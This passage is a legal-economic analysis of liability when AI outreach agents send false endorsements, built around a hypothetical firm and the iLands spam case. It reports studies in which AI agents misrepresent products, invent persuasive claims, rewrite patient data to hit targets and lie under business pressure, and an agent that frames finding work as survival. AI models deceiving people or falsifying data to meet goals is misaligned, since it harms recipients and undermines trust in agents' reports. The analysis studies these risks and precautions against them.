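The division between vendor and deployer is less clear when a platform runs agents that its users create. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes one such platform, iLands, which provides the infrastructure on which users' agents look for paid work. The agents can spend their earnings on the computing power they need to keep running, and in theory their users can make money too. In September 2026, the agents were sending unsolicited emails to journalists, lawyers and academics. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, received about 40 in a week.

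*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that one agent, "Yun", offered its services to the news site Futurism. The agent wrote that every action drained its token budget, so finding work was "a survival mechanic". iLands founder Kaixin Tang apologized to Sebo but said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. iLands then added an unsubscribe link that can block all emails from its agents.

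The reports do not say that these agents invented endorsements. But suppose Yun had told Futurism that Harbour Relief was a satisfied client. A user who told Yun to find clients and expected to keep the earnings would clearly be a deployer. The case against the user would be weaker if the user had only chosen a name and a personality and left the rest to the platform.

iLands would have trouble presenting itself as a mere supplier. Agents on its platform need money to keep running, which gives them a reason to solicit strangers. The platform-wide unsubscribe link shows that iLands can control outgoing email, and it may benefit when agents buy more computing power. A court could reasonably treat both iLands and the user as deployers. Tang's statement that nobody directed the emails would not help much, because Larkspur did not direct its agent to mention Harbour Relief either. In California,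 AB 316 would prevent both iLands and the user from arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously.

### What Larkspur could recover from its suppliers

Companies usually decide in their contracts who will pay when software causes a loss. Vendors and model providers commonly disclaim any promise that AI output is accurate and make the customer responsible for checking it. They often cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Frankfurt Kurnit also expects vendors to require human oversight as a condition of the contract. Larkspur would breach such a term because nobody read the emails.

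An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Larkspur could have asked the vendor to indemnify it for the agent's false statements, but a small customer on standard terms rarely gets such a promise. Some model providers do indemnify business customers against claims that AI output infringes intellectual property. Those indemnities often exclude trademark claims over the customer's use of the output in trade, which is what Harbour Relief's claim would be. The standard terms may also require Larkspur to indemnify the vendor, in which case Larkspur would have to pay for any judgment Harbour Relief won against the vendor.

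Suppose Larkspur pays the vendor $300 a month, or $3,600 a year, and has to refund $15,000 to the three charities and spend $20,000 on lawyers. Even if the vendor broke the contract, a liability cap of one year's fees would leave Larkspur to bear $31,400 of its $35,000 loss.

Larkspur has a better chance of avoiding the cap if the vendor misled it. If a salesperson promised that the agent mentioned only verified customers, knowing this was untrue, Larkspur could sue for fraud. Courts often refuse to enforce a cap against fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, and in some states against gross negligence too. Larkspur might also be able to cancel the subscription and get its fees back.

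If the charities sue only Larkspur, Larkspur can ask the court to make the vendor contribute to the damages, but it would have to show that the vendor was also liable to the charities. Contribution is harder to get for trademark claims, because the Second Circuit held in *Getty Petroleum v. Island Transportation* (1988) that the Lanham Act gives defendants no right to it.

These terms don't bind Harbour Relief, the 40 charities or the FTC, none of which agreed to them. They can sue Larkspur for the full amount even if its contract makes the vendor responsible. If they have a claim against the vendor, they can sue it too, regardless of its contract with Larkspur. Claims against Larkspur's suppliers matter most if Larkspur goes out of business, because the suppliers may then be the only companies left with money to pay.

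## What the rules give deployers reason to do

Suppliers' contracts usually leave the deployer with most of the loss from a false claim, so Larkspur has more reason than its suppliers to prevent one. How much Larkspur should spend on a precaution depends on what it costs, how well it works and how likely anyone is to make Larkspur pay for a false claim.

### When a precaution pays

In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of liability, Shavell (2005) considers a company that spends x on care. An accident that causes harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as the company spends more. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A company that always had to pay for the harm it caused would bear that whole sum, so it would choose the right amount of care by minimizing its own costs.

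Larkspur may get away with a false claim, so its calculation needs another term. For one campaign of 200 emails, a precaution pays if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × q × L

- c is the cost of the precaution.
- p₀ and p₁ are the chances that the campaign contains a false claim of support, without and with the precaution.
- q is the chance that someone discovers the false claim and holds Larkspur liable.
- L is what Larkspur then loses in refunds, damages, penalties and legal fees.

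Suppose L is $35,000 ($15,000 in refunds and $20,000 in legal fees) and p₀ is 50 percent. Larkspur could pay an employee $40 an hour to check every email before it goes out. At six minutes per email, this would take 20 hours and cost $800, and it might reduce the chance of a false claim to 5 percent. Larkspur could instead list the endorsements that the agent may cite and have software block any email that names another organization. This might take five hours, cost $200, and reduce the chance only to 20 percent, because the agent could still exaggerate a real endorsement or mention "a leading hunger charity" without naming it. All these figures are assumptions, since nobody has good measurements.

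On average, review then saves 0.45 × q × $35,000, and the list saves 0.30 × q × $35,000. The table shows the savings from each precaution minus its cost.

| Chance of liability (q) | Reviewing every email | Approved list |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2,350 | $1,900 |
| 10% | $775 | $850 |
| 3% | −$328 | $115 |
| 1% | −$643 | −$95 |

Neither precaution is worth its cost if q is below about 2 percent. The list is worth its cost above that and review is above 5 percent, but review is the better choice only above 11 percent. Review also costs more as the campaign grows. For 2,000 emails it would cost $8,000, while the list would still cost about $200.

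The table assumes that the three charities would have signed up anyway. If the false claim won their business, preventing it would also lose Larkspur those sales. If serving the charities costs $9,000, as assumed earlier, an undetected false claim earns Larkspur $6,000. The claim then loses money on average only if q is above 17 percent ($6,000 ÷ $35,000). The list saves money only above about 19 percent, and review only above about 22 percent. Refunds alone are therefore a weak deterrent, because a company that only has to return what it gained loses little by risking a false claim.

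### Care and the amount of outreach

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared how the two rules affect behavior. He distinguished the care a company takes each time it acts from how often it acts, which he called its level of activity. For Larkspur, care means checking emails, and activity means how many it sends.

Both rules can lead to the right amount of care. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so it takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so it takes reasonable care and avoids liability.

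Strict liability and negligence can lead deployers to send different amounts of outreach. Suppose Larkspur uses the approved list, but each batch of 200 emails still has a 20 percent chance of containing a false claim that does $10,000 of harm. Each batch then causes $2,000 of expected harm and costs $200 in precautions, for a total of $2,200. If a batch earns Larkspur $1,500, society would be better off without it. Under strict liability, Larkspur would face the full $2,200 and would not send the batch. Under negligence, it would pay only the $200 if a court considered the list reasonable care, so it would send the batch.

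Strict liability therefore has an advantage for AI outreach, because an agent can write another thousand emails for almost nothing. It also gives people a reason to take care in ways that a court cannot easily observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. In AI outreach, a log may record that an employee approved 200 emails but not whether the employee read them.

Full compensation may give recipients less reason to check claims themselves, but Larkspur can check the claim with much less effort. It only needs to look once in its own mailbox, whereas 40 charities would each have to contact Harbour Relief.

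### Which rules reward prevention

The claims that do not depend on what Larkspur knew give it the best reasons to prevent false statements, because staying ignorant does not improve its position under them. These are the FTC's claims for injunctions and refunds, Harbour Relief's trademark claim and the charities' right to cancel their contracts.

Fraud, civil penalties and the subject-line laws depend on knowledge, so they could discourage a company from reviewing its agent's messages. If knowledge adds $100,000 to Larkspur's loss, and a court treats any false claim that gets past a reviewer as known, the expected loss is 0.50 × q × $35,000, or $17,500 × q, without review and 0.05 × q × $135,000, or $6,750 × q, with it. Review is still worth its cost, but only if q is above about 7 percent rather than 5 percent.

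Larkspur has even less reason to check the emails once they have gone out. Searching the sent folder cannot stop a false claim that has already reached 40 charities, but it can give Larkspur the knowledge required for fraud or a penalty. Larkspur is therefore safer not searching if it does not intend to correct anything.

Courts can reduce this advantage by inferring knowledge when a company ignores a specific warning or arranges for nobody to read the replies. They could also infer it whenever a company failed to check, but then careless companies would face penalties meant for deliberate wrongdoing. It seems better to reserve the inference for companies that had a reason to suspect a problem, and to address ordinary carelessness through strict liability claims.

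### Why many false claims will cost the sender nothing

Detection is the weakest part of the system. Harbour Relief did not receive the emails, so it will probably learn of them only if a recipient asks it about the tool. If each of the 40 charities has a 1 percent chance of asking, the chance that at least one asks is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. If one in five of these inquiries leads to liability, q is about 7 percent. At that probability, the list is worth much more than it costs and review is worth slightly more, but neither is worth its cost if the false claim won the three customers. If the agent had made the claim in only one email, q would be 0.2 percent.

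Citing Harbour Relief is meant to create trust, and that trust may also make recipients less likely to notice that the endorsement is false. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), AI customer-service agents had a business reason to deny customers something they were owed. Among the 11 models that lied most often, simulated customers who began with low trust in the agent caught 72 percent of the lies, while those who began with high trust caught 32 percent. These figures may not apply to real charity managers.

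Even a victim who discovers the truth may not sue. Shavell gives the example of a $1 precaution that reduces the chance of a $100 loss from 100 percent to 1 percent. The threat of a lawsuit would make the precaution worthwhile, but suing would cost the victim $200, so the victim doesn't sue and the injurer has no reason to take the precaution. A charity with $5,000 at stake may likewise decide that a lawsuit would cost more than it could recover. More lawsuits would also cost money to process. Shavell cites older estimates that the liability system costs at least a dollar to run for every dollar that victims receive.

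Some deployers cannot pay a judgment in full. If Larkspur has only $10,000, a $35,000 judgment can cost it at most $10,000. Under the first set of assumptions, the list is then worth its cost only if q is above about 7 percent, and review only if q is above 18 percent. One of Shavell's remedies for this problem is to make another party liable if that party can control the risk, which supports holding vendors responsible when they run the agent themselves.

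### The danger of deterring useful outreach

If only some wrongdoers have to pay, the law can restore the incentive to avoid harm by making those who are held liable pay more. According to Shavell, a company should pay the harm it caused divided by its chance of being held liable. For $10,000 of harm and a 7 percent chance, that comes to about $143,000.

Damages of $100 or $1,000 per email raise what a company owes, but they aren't based on the harm or the chance that a violator avoids liability. A two-person company that sent 500 emails with the same mistaken subject line could owe $500,000 in California, even if no reader lost anything. That chance may also be small for subject lines, because lawyers can search their clients' inboxes for violations, as the wave of suits in Washington suggests. If few violators avoid liability, damages well above the harm lead companies to take too much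 care and send too few useful emails. Uncertainty about what courts consider reasonable care has a similar effect, because companies do more than the law requires in order to be safe.

The cost of a lawyer and an approval system would be hardest on small organizations, which might give up outreach altogether, while a large company can spread it over many campaigns. Schneier, who favors holding deployers responsible, accepts that liability could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unworkable. That would be good if a use is profitable only because other people bear the losses from its errors, but bad if the threatened damages were many times those losses. California's lower damages for companies with careful procedures are a sensible compromise.

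### Whether pressure for results produces false claims

The economic argument assumes that companies choose how much risk to accept. Several experiments suggest that a company can also increase the risk unintentionally by rewarding its AI for sales.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon, and tested them on another 1,024. For each product, 20 simulated customers read two pitches and chose one. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning pitches. The other, text feedback, also taught them to predict what the customers thought of the pitches. A separate model then checked the pitches for claims that the product description did not support.

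Text feedback raised Llama's win rate against the untrained model to about 56 percent. Misrepresentation increased from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, a relative rise of 14 percent. In one pitch, the model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the description had not mentioned. Misrepresentation also rose for Qwen, by 57 percent with the first method and 40 percent with text feedback, although its sales barely improved. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

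The effect was smaller than the percentages suggest, since Llama's increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. The abstract's main comparison, a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, also combines results from different training methods. Still, misrepresentation rose again when El and Zou used a second kind of simulated customer, and real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. A company that looked only at sales would have seen an improvement.

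Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models played prosecutors in historical London trials, using a fixed list of evidence to persuade a simulated juror. The researchers rewarded the models almost entirely for changing the juror's mind. With a skeptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models went on to invent claims in a test where they tried to persuade people to view a house. Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with greater success, but the reward did not distinguish them from invention.

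Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) similarly found, in *Used Car Salesbots?*, that a small model they trained to bargain for profit got better deals and became less honest.

A vendor might train a model on which emails win customers, but Larkspur did not train its model, so the closer comparison is an agent that simply has a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which they could reach a performance target by breaking a rule. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It declared the other 25 patients' test results to be data errors and rewrote them. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25 percent for most models.

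The effect of pressure is less clear in ordinary business correspondence. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. It classifies 12.6 percent as misaligned, and about two-thirds of those contained false factual claims. Agents short of stock were more likely to send such emails, but falling revenue had no detectable effect. Most of the false claims were about payments and deliveries, so the study does not show how often agents invent endorsements.

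These experiments suggest that rewarding a model only for persuasion can make it less truthful, and that some models cheat when merely given a target. None of the experiments measured false endorsements in real outreach, and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

### Precautions and the evidence for them

Choosing a model carefully is one precaution. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, which checked that each model knew what the customer was owed, GPT-5.5 never lied under business pressure alone and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. Newer models are not always safer. In the benchmark of performance targets, violation rates rose from one generation to the next in four model families and fell in five.

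A list of approved claims should give the exact wording each organization accepted, a record of its permission and a date for checking whether the claim is still true. The list also helps Larkspur show that it named real customers fairly. It is evidence of reasonable care and may reduce damages in California, but it is not a defense to a strict liability claim.

Software should enforce the list, because telling the agent to follow it may not be enough. El and Zou's models misrepresented products despite instructions to be truthful. In the vending-machine study, agents with access to a ledger of their payments made 137 false claims about payments, 73 percent of them within a simulated day of reading the ledger. An agent could similarly read Harbour Relief's refusal and still claim an endorsement.

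Reviewing emails before they are sent is the most direct precaution, and the one Willison thought the AI Village lacked. It works only if the reviewer can see the evidence, because "Harbour Relief has validated our tool" looks plausible to someone who has not read Harbour Relief's reply. Larkspur could reduce the cost by having software hold for review only the emails that mention another organization. If those were the 40 emails about Harbour Relief, reading them would cost $160 instead of $800.

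A second AI model could do some of this checking, but the evidence is mixed. The models that Wei and colleagues studied became worse at detecting fabrications, including their own, as training progressed, and improving their detection did not reliably make them more honest. Combining guidance on honest persuasion, training on clean examples and penalties for misconduct worked best. In the performance-target benchmark, however, models often rated their own conduct as unethical when asked about it afterwards. A separate check may therefore catch some violations, but it should compare the email with Harbour Relief's actual reply rather than assess whether the email seems honest.

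Logs limit the damage from false claims, though they don't prevent them. Larkspur needs them to identify the 40 charities that received the claim, and it may be able to show that a customer who wants a refund was not among them. But the same records can prove that Larkspur had received the refusal. Deleting them for that reason would be a serious mistake once Larkspur expects a lawsuit, because courts can punish the destruction of evidence.

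Once someone discovers the false claim, correcting it promptly matters most. A letter to all 40 charities would reduce later losses and help Larkspur deny that it approved the emails. The letter's main weakness is that some recipients will not read it, and people sometimes keep relying on false information after seeing a correction.

### Insurance

Insurers could reward these precautions. In Shavell's analysis, a company with full liability insurance still takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe that care and charges less for it. An insurer could easily check whether Larkspur has a filter and keeps logs, but not how attentively its employees read emails. If the insurer can't observe care, it will usually offer only partial cover, so that the company bears some of the loss.

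Many insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced a broad exclusion for claims arising from AI use, intended for policies covering professional errors and company directors' liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, released optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 2026. One of them removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", the part of a policy a company would look to after a dispute over its marketing.

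These exclusions change less for Larkspur than they might seem to, because standard general liability policies already exclude most trademark claims and violations of the CAN-SPAM Act. A professional or media liability policy is more likely to cover an invented endorsement, so Larkspur should check that policy for an AI exclusion. Some states also prohibit insurance against punitive damages or certain fines.

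When an insurance policy excludes a loss, a company with substantial assets has to bear that loss itself, so it has more reason to be careful. A company with few assets has little more to lose than before, and its victims lose their best chance of payment. Specialist insurers have started to sell separate cover for AI errors. Armilla began offering one such policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It pays when an AI system performs worse than expected, so it may not help a company whose agent was unreliable from the start.

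### Proposals for reform

One proposal is to require AI agents to identify themselves. Alan Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI systems could carry identifiers that people could use to look up information about them, such as past incidents. For outreach, an identifier could also name the deployer and give a contact address for complaints. This would help most when the sender is hard to trace, as with agents on a platform like iLands or with the Movchan Agency's fake publicists.

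Requiring identification would help much less with Larkspur's emails, which already named Larkspur. Dishonest senders could ignore the requirement or use false identifiers, while honest small organizations would have to comply. A public register of agents might also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

A more useful rule would require companies to send the named organization a copy of any claim that it supports a product. Harbour Relief would then have known about the false claim immediately, and q would rise sharply. But well-known charities could receive thousands of notices, many about true statements, and companies would not want to reveal whom they were writing to. A single notice of the proposed wording, without recipients' names, would avoid much of this. It would fit well with an approved list, since Larkspur would have to ask Harbour Relief once before its agent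 could cite the charity.

Lawmakers could also require deployers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell considers minimum asset requirements imprecise because they exclude some small companies whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. Compulsory insurance works better if insurers can observe companies' precautions, but otherwise it can make companies less careful. For a company that sends a few hundred sales emails, either requirement could easily cost more than the false claims it prevented.
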